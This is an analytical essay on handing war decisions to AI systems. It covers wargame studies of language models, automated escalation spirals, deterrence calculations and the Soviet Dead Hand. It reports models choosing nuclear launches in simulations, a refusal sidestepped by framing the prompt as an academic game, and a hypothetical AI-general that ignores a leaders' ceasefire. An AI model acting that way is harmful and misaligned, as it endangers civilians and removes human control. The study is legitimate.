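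Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the nuclear share significantly for only three models, and by at most 8.3 percentage points. So these models did not simply follow alarming wording. But one or two alarming sentences in a short question are mild pressure compared with Payne's prompts, in which everything pointed towards defeat.

In a smaller set of 25 scenarios, closer to a decision to start a war, the models chose how strongly to intervene against another country's nuclear programme. Every model chose the middle option, such as covert sabotage, in most of its answers. The share of answers choosing the most forceful option ranged from under 1 percent for Claude to 9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. However, the example printed in the paper swaps the descriptions of the strongest and weakest options. If the data contain the same mistake,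 these shares would be misleading.

The multiple-choice format leaves out many tools of statecraft, such as private messages and conditional offers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. In those answers, they usually combined the listed options or attached conditions to one of them. The original percentages are therefore an imperfect guide to what a model would do if it could choose any action.

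### The same decision in four languages

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a prompt could change a decision about nuclear war. Nine models advised a country called Alpha, which was competing with Beta for a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, so Beta could not retaliate. Touchent scripted the first nine rounds, and the models chose only the last move, on a scale from doing nothing (0) to a nuclear launch (10). The prompt stated that Alpha's leaders "expect you to WIN" and did not mention civilians. Touchent ran the scenario 30 times for each model in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with Alpha losing, level or winning.

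The table shows how often four of the models launched in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |

The Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro launched less often in Japanese, at least in some situations. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in at least 83 percent of runs in every language and situation. Other languages had mixed effects. French stopped Claude Sonnet from launching when Alpha was winning, but Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in every French run and in 53 percent of English runs. Opus never launched from a level position in English, but it launched in 30 percent of the Portuguese runs.

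Touchent then gave Claude Sonnet the English prompt for the winning situation and told it which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 37 percent of runs when it reasoned in Japanese and in 93 percent when it reasoned in English. Claude Opus had translated the prompts for the main experiment, but a faulty translation cannot explain this gap, because the rest of the prompt was the same English text. In the first experiment, Sonnet had launched in only 40 percent of runs with an English prompt that gave no instruction about reasoning. Adding an instruction to write its analysis in English, which had nothing to do with force, more than doubled the rate.

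Touchent's explanation is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on their victims, and that a model reasoning in Japanese picks up this way of thinking. The models' written reasoning partly fits this. Japanese answers often mentioned moral duty or millions of lives, which the prompt had not. In the English runs of the winning situation, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. This is a correlation from 30 runs, and something else may have caused both the words and the decision.

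The obvious objection to the experiment is that the prompt instructs the model to win and sets no penalty for killing everyone in Beta. This objection is strong when Alpha is losing, because only a launch can bring victory, but weaker when Alpha is winning. Alpha then holds 55 percent of the resource and Beta 10 percent, and a country gains nothing unless it plays a higher level than its opponent. Beta cannot go above level 8, so Alpha could guarantee a win by playing level 8. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run anyway. Its English reasoning, as printed by Touchent, cited the "residual uncertainty" of other moves, although playing level 8 would have left none. Its reasoning in the Japanese example included the facts that Alpha was already ahead and that the game set no penalty for a launch.

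The prompt left out the lives of a whole population, just as Arvania's engineers left out the value of a ceasefire. Some models, but not all, took those lives into account anyway, at least in some languages. A government could write such considerations into the mandate, but only the ones it thought of beforehand. And if Arvania's engineers tested the system in English and its ministers wrote the mandate in Arvanian, the tests might not show how the system would behave in a war.

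### One model in three experiments

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, so its results can be set side by side.

| Experiment | Situation | What GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, open-ended | Leads a state against a nuclear rival, up to 40 turns | Limited nuclear strike or higher in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | The same, with 12 to 20 turns | Limited nuclear strike or higher in 8 of 8 appearances |
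| Jensen and colleagues | Advises a real nuclear state on a single decision | Nuclear strike in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Advises a state told to win, against an enemy that cannot retaliate | Nuclear launch in 93 to 100% of runs, depending on language and situation |

How readily GPT-5.2 uses nuclear weapons depends on the task, including what the prompt asks for, what the enemy can do in return and how many chances the model gets, so no single figure could fit all four rows. The "strategic personalities" that Payne describes should therefore not be taken as fixed. He calls Claude a calculating hawk and found GPT-5.2 passive when it had time. In Touchent's game, GPT-5.2 launched almost every time, while Claude Opus 4.6, a later model than the Claude that Payne tested, never launched in English unless Alpha was losing.

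The win rates and percentages of nuclear use therefore apply only to these models in these games. Models released since may behave differently. The dependence on the prompt is more likely to matter for an AI-general, because it appeared across several models and study designs. It also matters more when an AI commands than when it advises, because in the pure case nobody could reword the mandate after seeing what the system did.

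It is unclear whether models would behave the same way in a real war. People who play strategy games fire weapons they would never use in life, and models' training data contain plenty of such games. Touchent presented his test as an academic game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. An AI-general built on such a model might refuse to fight at all. A military that had bought one would probably ask the developer to remove that reluctance, and the experiments cannot show how the model would behave afterwards. A government might also use the same framing to hide from a model that a war was real.

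The experiments also never put a model in command against a government run by people, the enemy an AI-general would most likely meet first. In Payne's and Rivera's games, the other side was also a language model. The enemy in Touchent's study followed a script, and the scenarios of Jensen and colleagues ended with the model's answer. Human leaders might recognise a model's habits and exploit them, or might be too frightened of it to take the risk.

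## What happens when two automated commands face each other

If Belmark also hands its strategic decisions to an AI system, neither side has anyone in command who can ask for an hour to think. Two such systems could turn an accident into a war that neither government wanted, and it is unclear how they would end it.

### How a crashed drone could start a war

Suppose both governments have told their systems to avoid war but also to protect their missiles from a surprise attack. One night an Arvanian surveillance drone has an engine fault.

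| Time | What happens | How the other side's system interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | The Arvanian drone crashes beside a Belmark radar station. | Probably an attempt to blind the radar before an air raid |
| 03:01 | Belmark jams every Arvanian drone near the border. | Jamming often comes just before an attack |
| 03:04 | Arvania moves its missile launchers out of their depot so that they would survive one. | Preparation to fire |
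| 03:15 | Belmark destroys six launchers. | The start of a war |
| 03:20 | Arvania bombs Belmark's airfields. | Proof that the crash was the opening move |

Officials wake the ministers at 3:10, and both cabinets meet at 3:45. By then they are no longer asking why a drone crashed. None of the interpretations was absurd, and each response made some sense given the interpretation behind it. In each system's records, the other side attacked first.

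Unmanned forces make such misunderstandings more likely. Remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive, even when the link is working, according to a 2024 Breaking Defense article on a wargame with large unmanned fleets on both sides. States also disagree about how serious it is to interfere with a drone. In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone and called it a hazard to navigation, while the United States called the seizure unlawful. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* uses the case to show how unclear the thresholds are. China returned the drone five days later, after talks between diplomats.

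*The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), by Burgess Laird of the research institute RAND, describes two other ways to misread an enemy. If NATO sent drone swarms against Russian air defences in Kaliningrad to help drive out an invading army, Moscow might see the raid as the start of an attack on its nuclear weapons, because Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same kinds of radars and command links. Laird also warns that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity could treat an enemy's pause as a chance to attack when the enemy meant it as an offer to talk. He was writing about weapons rather than strategic command, and an AI-general could at least be instructed to look for such offers, though it would still have to recognise them.

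### The flash crash comparison

Scharre's "flash war" would be a spiral of this kind, too fast for people to control. He compared it to a stock-market crash in an article excerpted by CNAS (2018), the think tank where he works. In the interview with Rodriguez, he said it might take several decades for war to become too fast for people to keep up with.

The best-known flash crash took place on 6 May 2010, when investors were already nervous about Greece. An investment firm was using an algorithm to sell about $4 billion of E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. It sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., and prices plunged. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers then returned and the price began to recover, although the firm's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, according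 to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Drum (2010) reported that the official investigation found no market manipulation, only a firm trying to hedge its investments. This supports Scharre's comparison by showing that a harmful spiral can start without anyone intending harm.

The market's recovery is harder to apply to war. The pause worked even though the selling program did not change, because it gave other traders time to return, and low prices gave them a reason to buy. A heavy bombardment gives no one a similar reason to de-escalate, and it may draw in allies and widen the war. Exchanges also cancelled some of the most extreme trades afterwards, which is not possible with an air raid.

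The Chicago exchange could stop everyone at once because all trading in the contract ran through its computers. Shares trade on many exchanges, and that day only the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling shares. Regulators suspected that this made the crash worse, according to Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash*. The following month they approved a rule that required every American exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 percent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains.

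The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants similar "circuit breakers" for military AI. A state could build one into its own system, and this might catch a malfunction. But it would not bind the enemy, and if only one side stops, the other can keep attacking without being fired on. Scharre says there is no good way to call a timeout in war, although Rodriguez, summarizing the interview, calls circuit breakers "vital". Both claims can be true if states have to agree on circuit breakers before a war.

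Wars are also slower than markets. During the 2026 war with Iran, the American commander Brad Cooper said that AI can turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*. But he was talking about sifting data, and aircraft still have to fly to their targets. The comparison with markets fits cyber operations best, missiles and drones less well, and an army that needs three days to move a brigade hardly at all.

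### A model of reply and counter-reply

A simple model shows when a spiral stops by itself. It is a simplified relative of the arms-race equations that the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson developed between the world wars. Let A and B be the levels of force that Arvania and Belmark use. At each step:

next A = 1 + a × last B

next B = 1 + b × last A

The constant 1 is the force, such as patrols, that each side uses even against a quiet enemy. The multiples a and b measure how strongly each side responds to the other. Both sides start from zero and move at the same time.

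| Step | Level on each side, both multiples 0.8 | Level on each side, both multiples 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 5.37 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 7.44 |
| 6 | 3.69 | 9.93 |
| 7 | 3.95 | 12.92 |
| Later | Settles at 5 | Grows without limit |

The outcome depends on a × b, the product of the two multiples. If Arvania uses one extra unit of force, Belmark adds b units in response, and Arvania then adds a × b units. If a × b is below one, each side's additions shrink with every round and the levels settle. If it is above one, the additions grow and the levels rise without limit.

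One calm side can therefore make up for an aggressive one. If Arvania's multiple is 1.5 and Belmark's is 0.4, the product is 0.6, and the levels settle at 6.25 for Arvania and 3.5 for Belmark. But the levels can also settle too high to be safe. If Belmark's multiple is 0.6 instead, the product is 0.9 and the levels settle at 25 and 16, which are both past all-out war if 10 is the level that represents it.

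The length of a step does not affect these numbers, but it does affect whether anyone can intervene. With multiples of 1.2 and steps of one minute, the levels pass 10 after seven minutes, before a cabinet can meet. If a step takes a day, the cabinets have a week. If they meet on the third day, when the level is 3.64, and reduce both multiples to 0.8, the level rises to 3.91 at the next step and eventually settles at 5. With a pure AI-general on each side, no cabinet can do this, so slower steps would help only if the systems used the time well, for example by finding the drone's broken engine.

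Real conflicts are less regular than the model. Armies run out of missiles, and governments look ahead instead of responding only to the last move. A response can also jump in size when people die. Nobody has measured the multiples of a real command system, so the model cannot predict whether two such systems would escalate.

### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, includes a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia. In the game, China is the dominant power in the region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. All four countries have AI and autonomous systems. Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

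The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, has described the moves. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from a central AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences fully autonomous, and China watched. Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side.

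When the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare. It sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship and shot down unmanned anti-submarine aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

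The researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. But Wong said the first human deaths "really raised the temperature", and the game was different afterwards.

RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, confusion and attacks on unmanned targets are more evident than speed. The lone destroyer would have puzzled the Americans even if events had moved more slowly. Attacks on unmanned ships and aircraft may have seemed low-risk, but they led Japan and the United States to sink a crewed submarine. A slower game might have ended the same way.

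The players also tried to signal resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were. An opponent may well miss this signal, because a warship looks the same from outside whichever setting its crew has chosen.

RAND thinks escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces at the front are machines. It is most likely when machines decide and people are at the front, because the decisions are harder to predict and the losses are harder to ignore. In RAND's wargame, Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the riskier one. An AI-general would probably create the riskier arrangement, since Sparrow and Henschke expect machines to replace planners before they replace infantry. But the side with more human control also lost the initiative and withdrew, so a government that fears defeat might conclude from the game that it should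 give machines more control.

RAND's wargame was a single game about imaginary systems, and the two sides differed in more than who made the decisions. War on the Rocks distinguishes exploratory games from those designed like experiments, in which researchers control the variables and play many times. RAND describes its report as exploratory, and the game can suggest how a conflict might escalate but not how often.

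CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled set of crisis games from early 2023, in which researchers randomly varied a rival's level of AI. The level had no observable effect on the players' strategy, which tended to combine several instruments of power. This counts against the idea that a rival's AI will frighten leaders into striking first. But people made the decisions in these games, so the result does not show what two machines would do.

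### When self-defence starts the war

A state could let a machine start a war without appointing an AI-general. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, describe how automated self-defence could lead to this. Underwater or aerial drones from two countries might meet and escalate in response to each other, or software might respond to a cyberattack by itself. In either case the state has in effect delegated the decision to go to war, although perhaps nobody thought of it that way when installing the system.

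The danger depends on whether an automated defence only blocks an attack or also strikes back. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles since at least the 1980s, as Scharre notes in the 80,000 Hours transcript. Shooting down a missile does little to escalate a conflict, but a system that also destroys the launcher has attacked the enemy's territory. A cyber defence that strikes back might attack the wrong country, since hackers often work through computers that belong to someone else.

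The UN Charter allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs, so a system that responds automatically has to judge whether one has occurred. In the drone example, each system could classify everything it did as self-defence. Scharre points out that soldiers can make sense of vague orders from their governments, such as "You're allowed to use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war". He doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences as soldiers do, though he accepts that they might.

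Erskine and Miller consider more direct AI contributions to decisions about going to war "imminent and inevitable", because organisations already use AI widely, it would be useful for such decisions, and there is pressure to keep up with rivals. Their examples of systems in use or under test are mostly software that advises people, such as tools for predicting attacks, so their case is stronger for advice than for automated self-defence. They worry that leaders will mistake AI's imitation of judgement for real judgement and hand over responsibility, rather than that machines will escape human control.

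### How two machines could stop

Each system would need a theory of victory, which CGSR's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026) defines as a plausible set of principles for overcoming an enemy. If the enemy does not give in as expected, the system has to revise its theory or settle. The language models that Salimi and colleagues tested on cyber-attacks rarely corrected a wrong first answer, which suggests they may also struggle to revise a theory of victory.

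Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so there is usually some deal that both would prefer to fighting on. The political scientist James Fearon used this point to ask why wars happen at all. One of his answers was that the two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose a disputed district is worth 100 points to each side, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 points by fighting on. Arvania's system estimates that Arvania has an 80 percent chance of taking the whole district. Fighting on is then worth 80 − 10 = 70 to Arvania, so it will not accept less than 70 percent of the land. Belmark's system puts Arvania's chance at 50 percent. Fighting on is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to Belmark, so it will give up no more than 60 percent, and the two sides cannot reach a deal. If both systems put Arvania's chance at 65 percent, Arvania would accept 55 percent or more and Belmark would give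 up as much as 75 percent, so they could agree on any share in that range.

Two automated commands could exchange thousands of offers in the time diplomats need for one, and they could run a joint simulation to bring their forecasts together. But the simulation would require honest data about each side's weaknesses, which the enemy could use if the talks failed. Scharre argues that military strength is harder to compare when it depends on software, because a state can count the enemy's ships but not judge its algorithms. So even if AI helps the two sides bargain, they might disagree more about which of them is stronger.

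Verification is also a problem, because satellites can show a brigade withdrawing but not whether Belmark has changed its system's instructions. In theory, two programs that could read each other's code could each commit to stop if the other did. But Belmark would have to prove that the code it showed was the code commanding its forces, and showing it might reveal how to defeat the system.

A ceasefire also has to survive accidents. In the model, a perfect ceasefire means the constant is zero and nobody is shooting. If a nervous soldier then fires a shot that counts as 0.5 and both multiples are still 1.2, each response is larger than the last, and the level passes 10 on the seventeenth reply. With multiples of 0.8, each response is smaller than the last, and the level falls back toward zero. A lasting ceasefire between two machines would therefore have to change how they respond to violations,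 as well as order them to stop shooting.

It is also unclear who could commit the two sides to an agreement. Under treaty law, a state acts through people, normally its president, prime minister or foreign minister. A government could promise in advance to honour whatever its system agreed, but a later government might refuse. A worse problem is that if the two presidents agreed on a ceasefire by telephone, a pure AI-general would not have to obey it. The UN Security Council can demand that both sides stop, but it cannot halt their missiles the way an exchange can halt trading.

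States could agree in peacetime on a stop signal that both systems would recognise, followed by a pause of perhaps six hours. Washington and Beijing might negotiate one through their planned channel for AI incidents. Both sides would have most reason to honour the pause if six hours made little difference to the war. That could be true of two armies in trenches, but not of a hunt for mobile missile launchers.

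Scharre also thinks that people will probably have to suffer and die for wars to end. If he is right, a war fought only between machines might put little pressure on either government to make peace. RAND's game suggests that people would not stay out of such a war for long.

### Could machines be safer opponents?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* objects that arguments about AI and escalation generally make strong negative assumptions about the effects of uncertainty. For example, a government that doubts its own system may use it more cautiously. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) is also sceptical of hype about how far AI will transform deterrence.

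Drones can also make restraint easier. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved a strike in response. He then cancelled it, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An AI-general could follow a rule that the loss of a machine never justifies killing people. But the 2019 strike was cancelled because a person reconsidered it.

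A machine could also send clearer signals than a human government, because it could respond to the same act in the same way every time and an enemy could learn what to expect. This holds for a program with fixed rules, but less so for language models, which often gave Jensen and colleagues different answers to the same question. A predictable system is also easier to exploit, because an enemy can learn exactly how far it can go without triggering a response.

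Programmed restraint corresponds to a low multiple in the model, but a system with moderate instructions can still escalate by accident. Suppose both systems have orders to answer each attack with 90 percent of the force they received, and both overestimate the enemy's attacks by a third. Each then responds with 0.9 × 1.33, or about 1.2 times the force actually used against it, and the exchange escalates without limit. Each system would still record that it had used less force than it received every time. Better sensors might help more than stricter orders.

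RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests that AI could contribute most to stability by exploring how crises might unfold, for instance by showing leaders where escalation tends to get out of control. It calls for human judgement to remain central, so its argument supports using AI as an adviser rather than a commander.

Restraint can also encourage the enemy. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a simulated Taiwan crisis with two versions of the US National Security Council, one using AI and one led by people. The team playing China thought that the AI version wanted to minimise confrontation, which made the team more willing to act aggressively. The human-led council also showed some restraint, choosing not to defend two groups of small islands by force, but it escorted ships through China's blockade and told China that it considered the attack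 on an American satellite an act of war. Americans played the Chinese side, so real Chinese leaders might have reacted differently. A machine could combine restraint and warnings in the same way, but the warnings would work only if the enemy believed them.

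## Automatic retaliation as a deterrent

A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would ruin the country that made it. Suppose Arvania and Belmark both have nuclear weapons, and Belmark destroys half of Arvania's cities. Arvania's president still has missiles, but firing them would save nobody, and Belmark would probably respond by destroying the other half. Belmark's leaders can foresee this and may attack in the hope that the president won't retaliate. If a machine fires the missiles automatically, they can't count on the president's restraint. This is the strongest strategic argument for taking a decision about war away from people.

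### Why giving up a choice can help

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that a side in a conflict can sometimes do better by removing its own options. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees her do it, because only he can now prevent the crash. If both throw out their wheels at once, both die. Throwing out the wheel is a commitment device, an arrangement that removes one's own later choice so that others believe a threat or promise.

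Schelling also showed that a threat can work without being certain. If two mountaineers are tied together, neither can believably threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in to get him to move back. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, apply his reasoning to machines. A computer does not take into account that a nuclear launch would be irrational or ruinous unless someone has programmed it to, so a leader who hands it the launch decision comes close to making an irrevocable commitment, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel.

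In a 1960 book, the RAND strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation, a "doomsday machine" buried deep underground and able to destroy all human life. A computer connected to sensors across the United States would set it off if it detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil. Kahn thought the machine would be frightening and persuasive, but he rejected it because nobody could control it and one failure would kill everybody.

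### The deterrence calculation

In the simplest version, a threat of retaliation deters an attacker if

p × D > G

where p is the probability of retaliation, D is the damage it would do to the attacker, and G is what the attacker would gain. Suppose Belmark would gain 70 from an attack and lose 100 if Arvania retaliated. If it puts the chance of retaliation at 0.6, its expected loss is 60, so the attack pays. At 0.95, the expected loss is 95 and the attack does not pay. Nothing has changed except Belmark's belief that Arvania would really do it.

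The threat starts to work when p reaches 0.7, so Arvania needs near-certainty only if it may have underestimated what Belmark stands to gain. Arvania could also leave p at 0.6 and raise the damage above about 117.

How much a machine helps depends on why Belmark doubts the threat. If Arvania's missiles would certainly survive but the president might not fire them, a machine addresses the doubt. If she would certainly fire but has only a 60 percent chance of having any missiles left, replacing her with a machine doesn't help, and Arvania would do better to buy submarines. If the missiles would survive but everyone with authority to launch them would be dead, a machine could help, but so could giving more people the authority.

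The machine could also launch by accident. If the chance of this is 0.1 percent each year, the chance of at least one accidental launch in 50 years is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. The table compares this risk with the risk of an attack that the machine might prevent, and assumes that either would lead to nuclear war.

| Yearly chance of attack without the machine | Yearly chance of attack with it | Chance of nuclear war in 50 years without it | Chance with it, including accidents |
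|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.15% | 0.05% | 7% | 7% |
| 0.05% | 0% | 2% | 5% |

The machine makes Arvania safer if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by more than it raises the yearly chance of an accident. It might help a country in constant danger, but it would make a fairly safe country less safe even if it deterred every attack. Nobody has measured either number, and the accident risk would vary rather than stay at 0.1 percent. Bruce Blair, a nuclear specialist at the Brookings Institution, wrote that the Soviet system's risk of accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a nuclear crisis. His article, Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, is one of the main sources on how that system worked.

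In the first row of the table, other countries gain too, because nuclear war becomes less likely. Their interests diverge from Arvania's if the machine is meant to deter a conventional attack. Suppose Arvania faces a 1 percent chance each year of an invasion that would end its independence, and the machine removes that danger by threatening a nuclear response. Over 50 years, Arvania would trade a 39 percent chance of conquest for a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war by accident, and its cabinet might accept that. But people in Belmark and countries downwind would bear much of the new risk without having agreed to it, and most of them would have survived the invasion. If Belmark builds a similar machine, the chance that at least one of the two launches by accident over the same period is about 10 percent.

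The machine also makes a failure of deterrence worse. An attacker may misjudge the odds of retaliation or not care about them, and attack anyway. Retaliation then follows with probability 0.95 instead of 0.6, and it kills millions of people after the threat has failed to prevent the attack.

### What the Soviet Union built

According to Hoffman, in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, Soviet leaders from Brezhnev's time onwards feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes. The Soviet system called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand, was meant to get the order to retaliate out even if they were dead.

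Blair based his account on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details. He described four steps:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a message to a radio station in the Moscow region. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it allows the station to act by itself.
2. Instruments there check for a break in communications with the general staff and for nuclear explosions nearby.
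3. If they register both, the equipment puts together a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to special rockets up to 600 miles away.
4. Those rockets fire themselves and spend about 30 minutes flying over the missile fields, broadcasting the order. The nuclear missiles can then launch without their local crews.

American intelligence had watched an exercise of this system on 13 November 1984 without recognising it. A communications rocket flew from a test site at Kapustin Yar and relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched 40 minutes after the rocket and flew towards Kamchatka.

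In Blair's account, a small team at the radio station carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else was automatic. The journalist Nicholas Thompson described a larger human role in Perimeter in a radio interview with Raz (2009). He said someone in the defence ministry had to switch the system on. It then looked for evidence of a nuclear hit and tried to contact the ministry. It shut down if anyone there answered, and otherwise gave the power to launch to "some junior official in a bunker". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of Thompson's findings describes a single man with a launch button, while other accounts put three duty officers in the bunker. Blair was later quoted calling the system semi-automatic.

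Soviet officials in a position to know also disagree about whether an automatic trigger entered service. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises interviews that a Pentagon contractor conducted with many of them around the end of the Cold War. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had explored automatic triggers but found them "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. Several others said the trigger had entered service, but for use only in a crisis.

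*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes an interview with a designer, Viktor Surikov. He said that he and his subordinates had designed a version in which seismic, light and radiation sensors would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or could not communicate. His institute's director and the Communist Party official in charge of military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and it was "never realized". However, Korobushin had told the same interviewer, months before Surikov's interview, that the system existed.

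The record of Surikov's interview is a summary from notes, and he was recalling decisions made about nine years earlier. Most of the testimony would be consistent if the Soviets deployed the command rockets and a staffed bunker but not the sensor trigger. Some witnesses would still be wrong about the trigger, unless they were using "automatic" loosely for a system in which an officer made the final decision.

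The dispute matters because the two versions are different kinds of delegation. If nothing launched until an officer acted, the Soviet Union had arranged for the decision to pass to a person whom an attacker would find hard to kill, rather than to a machine. The United States had done much the same with less machinery. Blair wrote that American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Versions of this arrangement existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s.

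### A deterrent that nobody announced

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviets have built a doomsday machine but have not yet told anyone, so it deters nobody. The real Soviet Union made the same apparent mistake. Thompson told Raz that it had not told even its own arms negotiators about its system, and that George Shultz, the American secretary of state when the system came into service, did not know about it. In the deterrence calculation, p is what the attacker believes, so a secret machine cannot raise it.

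Thompson gave several reasons for the silence. The Soviets were secretive by habit, and the Americans might have found a way to disable or trick a system they knew about. The most interesting reason is that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who saw incoming missiles on a screen would otherwise have had perhaps ten minutes to fire before losing the ability to. Because Perimeter would ensure retaliation even if he died, he could wait to find out whether the radar had detected an attack or a flock of geese. Thompson felt that the system had made the world safer.

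Raz doubted this, because the United States had publicised its own missile defence plan as a deterrent. Surikov's interview gives Thompson some support. Surikov said the basic Soviet position was to strike first, mainly because well-informed leaders did not believe their forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively. Leaders in that position have a strong reason to act on a doubtful warning, and a system they trusted to retaliate later would have weakened that reason. Explosions on Soviet soil and silence from Moscow are also less likely to be a false alarm than a signal from one satellite, as in Petrov's case.

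This is a reasonable argument for automation, but it differs from Schelling's. It depends on the leaders' confidence that they can wait, and a human officer in a bunker could give them that confidence as well as a machine could, if they expected him to obey. Perimeter is therefore weak evidence that removing human choice deters enemies.

Russian officials now speak publicly about the system. In 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev referred to the Dead Hand in an online exchange with Donald Trump. Trump made no concession and responded with a counter-threat, saying on 1 August that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions.

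### An American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States might need an automatic system of its own because its leaders had less and less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. They quote one estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes from launch to impact.

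They considered three other responses. The United States could put its missiles on roads and railways so that more would survive a first strike. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place its missiles close to its rivals, so that they felt the same pressure and agreed to negotiate. The fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response the president had approved beforehand, and direct the forces. They said this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

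Lowther and McGiffin were less committed to the idea than their title suggests. They wrote that AI is "no panacea" and that no one can train a system on repeated nuclear wars the way engineers trained a program on games of Go. They also said that the country's choice of option was not their primary concern.

Five years later, they took a firmer position in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. They proposed that each new president go through a set of possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and remind the president of the choice that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response itself. A president could switch it to automatic during a crisis and tell the enemy. To prevent mistakes,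 several differently designed algorithms would carry out each task, and a person would step in if their results differed.

This plan has advantages over the present arrangement. A president would have less than ten minutes to decide, and Lowther and McGiffin note that presidents do not take part in the nuclear exercises that would prepare them. Choices made calmly in advance may be better than choices made while running to a bunker. But manual mode would provide the same benefit without giving up human control.

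The plan's safety check also weakens the deterrent. If a disagreement between algorithms brings a person back in, an enemy has good reason to cause one, for example with decoys that fool only some of the designs. Arvania's deterrent would then stop being automatic during the kind of attack it was bought for. And if the designs share a flaw, they can all report the same false alarm, in which case the check wouldn't bring a person in.

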